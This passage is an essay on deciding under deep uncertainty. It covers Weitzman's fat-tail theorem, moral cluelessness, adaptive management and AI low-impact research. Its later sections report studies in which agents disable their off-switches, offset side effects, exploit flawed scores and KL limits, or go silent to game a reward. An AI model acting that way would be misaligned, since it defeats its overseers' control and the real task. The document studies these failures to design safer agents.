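In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed how ignorance can itself create a fat tail. His model compares the present with a future about two centuries away. *C* is future consumption minus the damage from climate change, with today's consumption set at 1. The argument has four main assumptions.

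- An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. Its value is C^(−η), where η (eta) measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.
- The logarithm of future consumption varies around a known average. How widely it varies depends on a scale, *s*, which nobody knows exactly.
- People learn about *s* from a finite number of observations, *n*. Their prior for *s* is proportional to s^(−k), so large values are unlikely but never impossible.
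- Nothing that people know in advance sets a minimum for future consumption.

Let *x* be the size of a loss, measured so that consumption falls to e^(−x) times its expected level. The value of an extra unit of consumption rises in proportion to e^(ηx). If outcomes followed a bell curve and people knew its standard deviation, *s*, the probability of a loss would fall roughly as e^(−x²/2s²). The probability would then fall faster than the value rises, so the expected value of an extra unit would be finite.

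But people do not know *s*, so they have to average over its possible values, weighting each by its posterior probability. This mixes many narrow bell curves with a few very wide ones, and the mixture has a fat tail. For very large losses, the probability falls only in proportion to 1/x^(n+k). The expected value is the sum of e^(ηx) times this probability over every possible loss, and it is infinite because an exponential eventually overtakes any power of *x*. More observations increase *n*, so the exponential overtakes only at a larger loss, but no finite number of observations makes the expected value finite.

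Weitzman thought there was a limit to what society should give up for anything, so he removed the infinity by assuming a minimum level of consumption below which civilisation ends. That minimum depends on λ (lambda), the rate at which a society would give up consumption to reduce the risk of its own destruction. If λ is 1,000, the society would give up about 1 per cent of its consumption to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk. The theorem is that, for any *n* and *k*, the expected value of an extra unit grows without limit as λ grows.

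In an example of Weitzman's, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a small risk of destruction depends heavily on λ, and nobody knows which λ is right. With λ at 1,000 and η at 2, a society's welfare is 1,001 − 1/C, where C is consumption and today's level is 1. Destruction counts as zero. Welfare today is therefore 1,000, and a 0.5 per cent chance of destruction lowers its expected value to 995. Giving up 83 per cent of consumption would also lower welfare to 995 (1,001 − 6), so removing the risk would be worth giving up to that much. The figure is 33 per cent with λ at 100 and 98 per cent with λ at 10,000.

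If Weitzman is right, the theorem leaves open how much people should pay to avoid an open-ended catastrophe, because the answer depends on a number that no amount of data can determine. It also does not rule out any particular action. Weitzman wanted economists to have to justify leaving out the extreme tail. He also asked whether the principle would "freeze all progress if taken too literally", and admitted he did not know the full answer.

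### Objections to the dismal theorem

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied within months. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions and does not apply to many kinds of uncertainty. Nordhaus (2010) argued that those conditions depend on the structure of the uncertainty and on people's aversion to risk.

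If η is 2, n + k is 100 and constants are ignored, the power x¹⁰⁰ stays ahead of the exponential e^(2x) until *x* reaches about 280, which corresponds to consumption of about 10⁻¹²² of its expected level. World spending would have to shrink to far less than a cent before the infinity began to appear. The infinite price also applies only to the first guaranteed unit. If society could set aside even a small store that was certain to survive, consumption could never fall below it, and the value of anything further would be finite.

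These objections remove the infinity, but not the problem shown by the range from 33 to 98 per cent. Weitzman defended the theorem in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), and Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas about fat tails than to the technicalities. The basic idea is still a reason to be wary of calculations that stop at an arbitrary point.

Deciding where the warning applies takes judgement about the particular system. For climate change, Weitzman combined 22 studies with an allowance for gases that warming would release from frozen soils. He estimated that doubling greenhouse gases had a 5 per cent chance of eventually causing more than 10°C of warming and a 1 per cent chance of causing more than 20°C. He called these figures "unbelievably crude". In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged that doubling carbon dioxide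 would very likely cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming. This range suggests a thinner tail than Weitzman's, but it leaves out some of the slow releases he added.

Weitzman and Taleb's group also disagree about genetically modified crops. Weitzman worried much less about them than about climate change, because countless combinations of genes have already arisen in nature and the survivors are hard to displace. Taleb and colleagues reply that natural variants arose gradually and locally, so harmful ones died out before they could spread, whereas a seed company can put a new gene into crops across whole continents at once. Both sides worry about fat tails, but they disagree about whether nature's record is a fair precedent, and the theorem cannot settle that question.

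### Effects that never end

Even an action that doesn't threaten ruin can have effects that nobody can bound. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman used this point to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences.

Lenman starts from how easily actions change who is born. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. Even a slight delay will almost certainly change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a consequence of the decision to help.

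MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* sets out the rest of the argument. The foreseeable consequences of most important actions are a tiny fraction of their actual consequences. If the right action is the one whose actual consequences are best, then hardly anyone can tell whether an action is right. Nobody could even tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, since it too changed who was born ever after. But people can tell that he did, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

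Greaves points out that the problem affects any plausible moral theory, because all such theories give some weight to consequences. In *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, Friederich (2025) mentions a related difficulty for theories that forbid causing serious harm. If any action might cause such harm centuries later, a person who took the prohibition literally could do nothing.

### Whether the effects fade or cancel out

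The traditional reply is that an action's effects die away. G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that the later effects become trifling changes spread over a wide area, and J. J. C. Smart compared them in 1973 to ripples on a pond. Greaves thinks the example of the old lady refutes this. In that example, the lives that depend on the action are as important as any others, and their number probably grows with each generation.

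Greaves uses a random walk to answer another reply, that the good and bad effects will cancel. In a random walk, each step goes forwards or backwards with equal probability. Some steps cancel, but the average distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, from about 80 steps after 10,000 to about 800 after a million. If helping an old lady across the road leads to a million independent effects, each as good or as bad as her safe crossing is good, their total, good or bad, will probably be far larger than the good of helping her across.

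Greaves therefore accepts that nobody can know which of two actions will turn out better, but denies that this matters for deciding what to do. A decision depends on expected consequences, which weight each possible outcome by its probability. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but so might refusing to help, and there is no reason to think either more likely. These possibilities cancel out, leaving only the foreseeable good of helping. Greaves calls this situation simple cluelessness.

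The reply requires some form of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman rejects that principle, and in its general form it does lead to contradictions. Suppose all you know about a book is that its cover is a single colour. The principle gives red a probability of a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but a tenth if they are red and nine other colours. Greaves concedes that nobody has worked out exactly when the principle holds, but thinks it plainly holds for two stories that differ only in which action starts them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes this and argues that the distinction between simple and more serious cases fails.

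Lenman also objected that an expected value of zero should not count the same when it comes from total ignorance as when it comes from knowing that an act will have no important effects. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, responds by imagining a magic box that, if opened, will either cause a future holocaust or prevent one. Anyone holding the box should be anxious and badly want more information, but if none is available, they have no more reason to open it than to leave it shut. The essay concludes that ignorance can justify anxiety without changing the decision, and I find no flaw in this argument for cases that really are symmetrical.

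### When there are reasons on both sides

Most large interventions are not symmetrical in this way. Greaves describes a harder problem, complex cluelessness, which arises when there are reasons to expect one option's unforeseeable effects to be better, different reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two. Her main example is giving away bednets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators count the young children the nets save, but saving children also changes the size of the population, both directly and through later births. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would do harm and that it would do good, and the total effect may be larger than the benefit to the children themselves. Because these arguments are not symmetrical, the principle of indifference does not apply. Greaves also gives the examples of going to war and raising taxes to pay for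 schools.

One response is to act on a best guess. Greaves explores an alternative, in which a person keeps a set of probability estimates because the evidence does not favour any one of them. Suppose a project is better than doing nothing on some estimates and worse on others. A liberal rule permits both options because neither is worse on every estimate, while a restrictive rule permits neither because each is worse on at least one. Under a third rule, there is no definite fact about which option is permissible. Greaves thinks this rule best captures the discomfort of such choices.

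None of these rules favours caution. If complex cluelessness is as widespread as Greaves suggests, total consequences don't settle whether to act, so banning an intervention is as hard to justify on those grounds as going ahead with it. Greaves is tentative about how much this matters. People face the same problem when choosing a career, and most choose without being paralysed.

Friederich argues that this problem matters less for projects with near-term aims, using a distinction between sensitive and insensitive causes. A sensitive cause produces its effect only if many other details are just right, as when a delay at a kerb leads to the birth of a particular child. An insensitive cause works in a wide range of conditions, as smoking causes lung cancer in people with very different lives. Sensitive effects usually give no reason to choose one option over another, so planners can concentrate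 on the insensitive ones. The cane toad's poison was an insensitive cause, because it killed large lizards across tropical Australia regardless of the weather or who was in charge. The deaths were therefore predictable in principle, but only by someone who thought to ask about the poison.

### Outcomes missing from the list

Greaves's methods assume that people can describe the possibilities, even if they cannot agree on probabilities. That assumption fails when people are unaware of some possibilities. Devjani Roy and Richard Zeckhauser, in "Grappling with Ignorance" (2015), distinguish people who know that their list of outcomes is incomplete from people who do not realise it. The first group can at least allow for surprises, for instance by asking how often major ones have occurred in similar situations.

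The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, "reverse Bayesianism" (2013), for revising probabilities when a person becomes aware of a new possibility. The person assigns it a probability and reduces the old probabilities in proportion. An official in 1935 might have thought it 80 per cent likely that toads would reduce the number of beetles and 20 per cent likely that they would make no difference. A colleague then suggests that the toads might increase the number of beetles by poisoning the lizards that eat them. If the official gives this a probability of 25 per cent, the other two fall to 60 and 15 per cent, which keeps their ratio at four to one. The rule provides no method for choosing the 25 per cent.

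Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in "Belief Revision for Growing Awareness" (2021) that becoming aware of a new possibility should sometimes change even the ratio between the probabilities of the old ones. Someone whose partner claimed to be working late sees the partner enter a friend's house, and suspects an affair. Then it occurs to them that the two may be planning a surprise party. That would explain the lie innocently, so an affair should now seem less likely relative to an ordinary friendship. If Steele and Stefánsson are right, an unlisted possibility can both add a missing risk and show that the probabilities already on the list were wrong.

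Karni and Vierø's later work allows a list of possible outcomes to include "something nobody has thought of". Past surprises may suggest a probability for this entry. The size of the harm is harder to estimate, for the same reason that it is hard to estimate the chance of disaster if a safety argument is flawed. Without an estimate of the harm, the expected loss is unknown even if the probability is known to be 1 per cent.

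Anthony DiGiovanni's essay series *The Challenge of Unawareness for Impartial Altruist Action Guidance* (2025) draws the most sweeping conclusion, that somebody who cares equally about everyone, at all times, should suspend judgement about which of any two options is better. DiGiovanni argues that people are unaware of so many important long-run possibilities that their estimates of an action's total value should be extremely imprecise. The range of estimates for any two options would include some on which the first is better and some on which the second is. If this is right, total effects cannot settle whether to carry out any large intervention, and people would have to choose on other grounds, such as keeping promises or helping those in front of them.

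The conclusion depends on how much the unlisted possibilities should widen the estimates. A critic can reply that ignorance affecting both options equally gives no reason to widen the estimate of the difference between them, as in simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni answers that people have no grounds for assuming that it does affect both equally. This answer is persuasive for a new organism or a change to the climate, because one option takes the system into conditions that the other avoids.

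### How fast influence decays

Christian Tarsney makes the idea of fading effects more precise in "The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism" (2023). Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on effects in the very distant future. In Tarsney's model, an action makes some lasting state of the world, such as the survival of civilisation, more likely. Later events outside anyone's control can cancel the difference, for example by destroying the civilisation that the action saved. If such events occur at a constant rate of *r* per year, the chance that the difference lasts for *t* years is e^(−rt).

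If *r* is 0.1 per cent a year, the difference has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. The chances compound as they do in the argument from ruin, but here the compounding reduces an action's influence. If the difference is worth a fixed amount for each year it lasts, its expected total is that amount divided by *r*, or 1,000 years' worth. A steady rate of decay therefore bounds the expected effect.

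The bound is much looser if the stakes grow. In one version of the model, civilisation spreads through space and its value increases with the cube of time, so the expected total is proportional to 1/r⁴ instead of 1/r. The value of *r* is also unknown. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that it is 0.1 per cent and a 1 per cent chance that it is one in a million. Even with fixed stakes, the expected total rises to about 11,000 years' worth, and nine-tenths of that comes from the unlikely case. As in Weitzman's model, the extreme case dominates because one number is uncertain. Tarsney finds that the far future often matters most in expectation, but on some views of the world only because of tiny probabilities of enormous gains.

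The model also applies only to differences that somebody can describe, such as whether civilisation survives. It does not imply that the effects of helping the old lady fade, because the children born as a result still lead different lives. An action's unpredictable influence may keep growing even as its predictable influence decays.

Bounding a specific harm up to a specific date avoids much of this difficulty. In 1935 officials could have asked whether toads would halve a lizard population by 1985 without knowing anything about who would be alive in 2935. The philosopher Joe Slater makes a related point about "closed scenarios", cases described so that effects cannot spread indefinitely, in which consequentialists can still judge an action. Setting a date limits what the planner has to predict, although it does not close a real ecosystem. The planner must give up any claim that the project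 is best for all time, and a harm that nobody listed could still occur before the date.

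## The case for small steps and limited departures

Setting a date still leaves harms that nobody listed, and one response is to stop trying to list them. If a step is small, monitored and reversible, a surprise does little harm and people learn from it. Queensland could have taken such a step in 1935 by releasing only the 51 male toads that Mungomery had caught. They could not have bred without females, and their release might have shown that lizards died from eating the toads.

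### Changing one thing at a time

The philosopher Karl Popper defended this approach to politics as "piecemeal social engineering" in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). A piecemeal reformer makes one adjustment, compares the result with the prediction, and corrects any mistakes before making another adjustment. Popper contrasted this with utopian engineering, which rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint. When everything changes at once and the outcome is bad, nobody can tell which change was responsible, so utopian reformers cannot learn from their failures. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he added that the two approaches differ less in scale than in caution and readiness for surprises.

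The American political scientist Charles Lindblom thought that officials already worked this way and were right to. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), he described administrators who consider only a few policies, each slightly different from the present one. They need to predict only the differences, and they can draw on experience of similar policies. They overlook some consequences, but Lindblom expected the people affected to complain, since most interests have a watchdog. Nobody did this for the lizards of Queensland, and forty years passed before the first survey of the toads' effect on wildlife. The policy scholar Yehezkel Dror replied to Lindblom in 1964 that muddling through works only where present policies are tolerable and where problems and the means of solving them change slowly.

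The ecologist C. S. Holling turned the idea into a method for managing forests, fisheries and rivers in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978), which he edited. Managers write down what their model predicts, choose an action partly because its result will test the model, monitor the result, and revise the model and the plan. One of Holling's cases shows how a series of successful small steps can go wrong. From the 1950s, foresters in New Brunswick, Canada, sprayed insecticide to save trees from the spruce budworm, the caterpillar of a moth. The spraying protected the trees, but it also preserved the mature forest on which the budworm feeds, so a large area remained vulnerable to an outbreak if the spraying ever stopped.

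### Collingridge's dilemma

The foresters had met a problem that David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol was one of his examples. Car makers had designed engines for the fuel and oil companies had built refineries to produce it, so removing the lead meant changing both.

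Small steps therefore protect people only if a harm becomes visible before the step becomes too hard to undo. A breeding organism leaves very little time to notice the harm. Officials could easily have destroyed 101 toads in a pen, but soon after the August release nobody could have caught them all.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and correct cheaply, and which do limited damage if the correction comes late. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. A planner following his advice should prefer several small power stations to one huge one, equipment that takes two years to build to equipment that takes fifteen, and a system that still has working rivals to one that has driven them out. This is a sound way to rank alternatives, but it helps little when every option is hard to reverse. Flexibility can also cost money,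 since the huge power station may produce cheaper electricity. Whether it is worth the extra cost depends on how much people expect to learn.

### The value of waiting

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed how to include learning in the calculation. Suppose a dam that nobody could remove would yield 10 now and later either gain 30 or lose 40, with equal probability. Building it now has an expected value of 10 + ½ × 30 − ½ × 40 = 5, so the dam would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

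But suppose a study will reveal which outcome is coming. A planner who waits for it gives up the first 10 and builds only if the outcome will be good. Waiting is worth ½ × 30 = 15, or 14 if the study costs 1.

Without the study, waiting would be worth nothing, because building later would have an expected value of −5 and the planner would never build. So the entire value of 15 comes from the information. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Arrow and Fisher were writing about the environment, but *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) notes that they accepted that the concept could be used more widely, since other decisions also combine uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn.

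The advantage of waiting depends on how hard the dam is to remove. If the planner could demolish it after bad news at a cost of *c*, building now would be worth 10 + 15 − c/2, which beats waiting for a free study whenever *c* is below 20. Acting at once is often better when a mistake is cheap to undo.

The source of the information matters as much. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anybody built. If only the finished dam can reveal the outcome, the planner learns nothing by waiting, so waiting is worth 0 and the planner should build and take the 5. Building might be worth more than 5 if other rivers would respond the same way, because the planner could use what the first dam revealed to decide whether to dam the others. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) includes this in a model of choice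 in which an agent values an action for both its immediate payoff and what the agent learns from it.

A small trial is a compromise. Suppose a dam a tenth of the size yields 1 now, loses only 4 if the news is bad, and can grow to full size if the news is good. Its value is 1 + ½ × 30 − ½ × 4 = 14, almost as much as a free study. However, this value assumes that the small dam reveals what the large one would do. If the harm begins only above some threshold, the trial always looks good and the planner always expands. The plan is then worth 1 − 5 = −4, less than committing blindly.

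### Low impact as a rule for artificial agents

AI researchers have tried to write the same caution into artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Designers cannot list everything an agent should leave alone, so Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed penalising it for changing the world in any important way. The agent would maximise

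U = u − μR

Here *u* is the agent's score on the task, R is its impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. The designers cap *u* so that an enormous success cannot outweigh an enormous impact.

To measure impact, Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which the agent never came on. They imagine a start signal that passes along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through. They describe the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. One version of the penalty is then

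R = the largest value, over all worlds w, of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not X)|

V_w is the list of values that those quantities take in world *w*. If every list is about as probable with the agent as without it, R is close to zero. The designers do not have to guess which quantities the agent might disturb, because the agent could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them.

The measure deliberately excludes effects that nobody could have predicted. If the agent gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and the voter's whim then decides an election, the impact still counts as low. This is reasonable for effects that are equally likely to be good or bad, like those of helping an old lady across the road. But although the designers no longer need to foresee side effects, the agent still does, because it calculates R from its own predictions and a harm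 it doesn't foresee adds nothing to the penalty.

Setting μ is also difficult. An obvious method is to start with a value so high that the agent does nothing, and lower it gradually until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the agent might stay idle through a million small reductions and then go straight to dangerous behaviour at the next one.

### Keeping options open

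Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an agent for closing off possibilities. At each step they subtract β × d from its reward, where β sets the weight of the penalty and *d*, the relative reachability measure, is

d = the average, over all states s, of max(reach(b, s) − reach(c, s), 0)

The current state is *c*, and *b* is a baseline for comparison. The function reach(x, s) ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher the faster the agent could get from *x* to *s*. Closing off many states therefore incurs a larger penalty than closing off a few. A cruder rule, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

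This measure would have heavily penalized releasing the cane toads, even if nobody knew they were poisonous. Once the toads had spread, no future without them was reachable. An official could have predicted this knowing only that toads breed and that nobody could catch them all. The best argument for this approach is that irreversibility is sometimes much easier to foresee than harm.

The choice of baseline causes problems. In one of the small simulated grid worlds Krakovna and colleagues used for their tests, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry diner. When the baseline was the starting state, the agent took the dish off the belt, because the diner would have eaten the sushi, an irreversible change.

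An alternative baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. In another test, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a moving belt before it broke. With this baseline, several versions of the penalty led the agent to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

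They avoided both failures by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, and by projecting both cases forward to catch delayed effects. Relative reachability then scored close to the optimum in all three of their main tests. The remaining weakness is that doing nothing may itself be disastrous. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash that spills the passengers' coffee anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it.

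People judging a plan to cool the planet face the same choice of baseline. The plan may look like preservation if they compare it with today's climate, but it is a drastic change from the warmer climate that would otherwise come.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, broadened the idea from states the agent can reach to goals it could achieve. The designers supply a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the agent tries to keep its ability to pursue each of them unchanged. For an action *a*:

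penalty(a) = the sum, over the auxiliary goals i, of |Q_i(a) − Q_i(nothing)|

adjusted reward = R(a) − λ × penalty(a) ÷ (the sum of Q_i(nothing))

R(a) is now the reward for the task itself. Q_i(a) is the total reward the agent could expect on goal *i* if it took action *a* and then did its best for that goal, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose three auxiliary goals are each worth 10 if the agent does nothing, and an action would change them to 10, 4 and 13. The penalty is 0 + 6 + 3 = 9, or 0.3 of the original total of 30. With λ at 0.67, as in most of the experiments, a task reward of 1 falls to about 0.8.

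The method penalises gains as well as losses because an agent that prevents people from switching it off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. Turner and colleagues tested it on five small grids, where an agent could do harm by pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, or interfering with a moving pallet. An agent with a perfect model of its world passed all five tests. A version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test, and relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests. Turner and colleagues expected that relative reachability would also pass if it used their baseline and penalised gains, so the results support those two choices more than the wider set of goals.

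In one of the grids, as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to prevent the side effect. This suggests that different goals often depend on the same things, so protecting some arbitrary goals also tends to protect the one the designers failed to write down.

But these methods protect only the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. If the agent ruins a field it would never have had a use for, the penalty may be small even though the farmer loses everything. A review of the research, *Low impact agency* (2023), concluded that there were still many problems even in defining low impact.

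### Tests with software agents

Recent work applies these ideas to language models that use software tools. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces the interest in reversibility to the earlier grid experiments. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) still defines side effects by comparison with doing nothing, but counts only changes that the agent cannot freely reverse within agreed limits of time and cost. *POLAR* (2026) scores tool calls by whether the agent could reverse them. A call with an exact inverse keeps its full weight, a call that can only be compensated for keeps part of it, and a call that uses something up or sends it outside scores zero.

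*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact reversal: somebody must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent must have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. Even then, restoring the old state can do harm. In the paper's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file recovered the original text but erased edits a colleague had made since.

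The researchers drafted labels for how hard the effects of 536 software tools are to undo, and put 115 tools in the hardest class. One of them, with help from an AI system, then reviewed a sample of 150 and rated 148. Only 75 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more cautious. If specialists disagree this often about single software commands, they will probably disagree more about whether a change to a river basin can be reversed.

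Penalties can also reduce useful work. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents received requests for favours, some of which would harm an absent team. With a penalty for that harm, agents caused it in 24.1 per cent of the harmful requests, down from 43.9, but the share of favours they granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent. The researchers had named the harm in advance, which made it easier to avoid than harms nobody has listed. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust a penalty like Turner's after each observed violation, and note that this method is less suited to rare catastrophes.

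### Quantilizers

Another approach keeps an agent close to what trusted people already do. In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that does not simply choose the action with the highest score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and does not consider whether it causes a crash. The agent's most profitable plan might also be the most destructive.

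A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, such as the actions that a careful person might take, with their probabilities. It ranks them by score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks at random from that fraction according to the original probabilities. To make those probabilities add up to 1 again, it multiplies each of them by 1/q. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before, which gives the bound

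expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the trusted distribution

If *q* is 0.1 and the trusted distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of harm, the quantilizer's chance is at most 1 in 100,000. This bound requires no list of possible harms, and it holds even if the score is badly wrong and every harmful action is in the top tenth. An agent that always took the highest-scoring action would have no such limit, because that action might be the one-in-a-million harmful one.

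The rule requires a distribution that is already safe, and few large interventions have one. If 1 in 20 past releases of organisms had ended badly, the bound at q = 0.1 would allow up to a 50 per cent chance of harm. The bound also weakens with repetition. After ten separate choices at q = 0.1, a harmful sequence of actions could be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Applying the rule once to a whole plan avoids this, if someone can estimate how likely a careful person would be to produce each plan.

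Some experimental evidence supports not always choosing the highest-scoring option. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied robot controllers that choose among 75 candidate actions using an imperfect scorer. Choosing at random while favouring high scores raised the rate of safely completed tasks by about 8 to 9 percentage points from 43.8 per cent. Most of this gain was lost when high scores were favoured only slightly. The method is related to quantilization, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

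### Limits on divergence

Developers of language models more often limit a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. If π is the new policy and π₀ the trusted one, the divergence is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the sum, over all actions a, of π(a) × log(π(a) ÷ π₀(a))

The KL divergence of a policy π from a baseline policy π₀ is zero when the two match and grows as π favours actions that π₀ would rarely take. An online essay, *To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence*, proposes giving a powerful model a fixed budget of divergence from a weaker model that people trust. The essay concedes that the resulting bounds on catastrophe are very weak, and a reader's comment explains why. Even if the trusted model has only a 1 in 1 trillion chance of stabbing somebody, the penalty for doing so is the natural logarithm of a trillion, only about 28.

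At q = 0.1, the quantilizer's divergence from the trusted distribution is about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), and it can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million harm only to 1 in 100,000. Another policy with the same divergence could raise that probability to about 20 per cent by concentrating most of its divergence on the one harmful action. A cap on how much any single action's probability can grow is therefore far stronger than a cap on the average.

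The reader suggested limiting the powerful model to the trusted model's most likely actions, which together make up 98 per cent of its choices. That would exclude a rare harmful action if a few actions account for nearly everything the trusted model does, but not if its choices are spread over thousands of about equally unlikely actions, because most of those would fall inside the 98 per cent.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports better results from a different measure, the chi-squared divergence, especially when it compares the situations that policies lead to instead of the actions they take. One mathematical reason to expect this is that the same quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of 9, and no policy within that limit could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million harm above about 0.3 per cent.

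In practice, KL limits often help. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), a language model trained with ten times the KL penalty weight scored lower on the flawed measure used in training but won more comparisons of quality. But *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that staying close to a mediocre policy also caps performance, and that loosening the limit lets the agent exploit mistakes in its score again. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) adds that the penalty can fail if errors in the score have fat tails. Unless the score has a ceiling, a policy can then gain a huge score from very rare, vastly overrated actions while doing no better in reality than the trusted policy.

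A deeper problem arises when the trusted policy is itself a learned model of what people do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the limit may then barely constrain the agent in new situations. A careful imitative model is uncertain about what people would do in unprecedented circumstances, so it assigns some probability to many behaviours that they would never choose, especially simple ones. An agent can wait for an unprecedented event and then switch to such a behaviour. The switch uses up some of the permitted departure from the trusted policy, but continuing the behaviour uses almost no more. More training data hardly helps, because simple unprecedented events keep occurring.

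They tested part of this argument with a language model playing a teacher. The more positive its student's replies, the more reward it received. A KL budget limited how far it could diverge from the original model. The teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then tended to say nothing back, and an empty reply received a safe, neutral score. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. When another model compared transcripts, it preferred the original teacher to the one trained with the larger KL budget 88.7 per cent of the time.

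In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the divergence per word was smaller. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to limit the total divergence instead of the divergence per step. They also propose replacing the imitator with a more pessimistic one that asks for help when it is unsure.

### Small steps that add up and changes meant to be large

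Separate decision-makers can exceed a safe total even if each takes only a small step. William Odum's "Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions" (1982) describes how hundreds of separate decisions to convert small tracts destroyed almost half of the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts between 1950 and 1970, though nobody had planned it. Armstrong and Levinstein see the same risk in a series of low-impact agents. They suggest making each agent indifferent to whether the others exist, but say this patches one problem without proving that no others remain. Among people, the equivalent of a total budget would be a shared record of marsh lost, with somebody who has the power to refuse the next conversion.

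The opposite difficulty is that some projects are worth doing only because their impact is large. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine aiming a laser to deflect an asteroid, which a low-impact agent would refuse to do. Their solution uses two agents, one to supply the horizontal coordinate and one to supply the vertical. Each is designed to consider only worlds in which the other is switched off. Each therefore expects the laser to miss and judges its own impact to be low, but together they hit the asteroid. The penalty still discourages each agent from doing anything else, such as escaping or hiding something dangerous in its answer. The scheme fails if the agents can observe each other.

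This works because the designers can reduce the wanted effect to two numbers and exempt it from the penalty. Cooling the planet is harder to separate from its side effects, because it also changes rainfall. If the designers exempt everything that follows from cooling, the penalty no longer covers drought. If they exempt only the temperature, the penalty for any change in rainfall may rule out the project. They would have to predict the changes in rainfall before deciding which to allow.

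## The case that a learned model can map a safe region

A learned model might predict the effects of an intervention. Researchers in safe exploration, a branch of machine learning, also use the model to decide what to try next. They begin with actions already known to be safe, fit a model to the results, and try a new action only when even the pessimistic end of the model's prediction is acceptable. Each result can show that more actions meet this test, so the mapped region grows. The method doesn't require an understanding of the whole system, provided that the harm can be measured and that similar actions have similar effects. In effect, this is the small-step approach with an explicit rule for how large each step may be.

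### How SafeOpt works

The best-known method is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. It searches a finite list of actions for the best one and is designed never to take an action whose outcome falls below a threshold, *h*. The outcome of action *x* is f(x). The function f is unknown, but each trial measures f(x) with some random error.

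1. Starting set. The user supplies at least one action that is safe.
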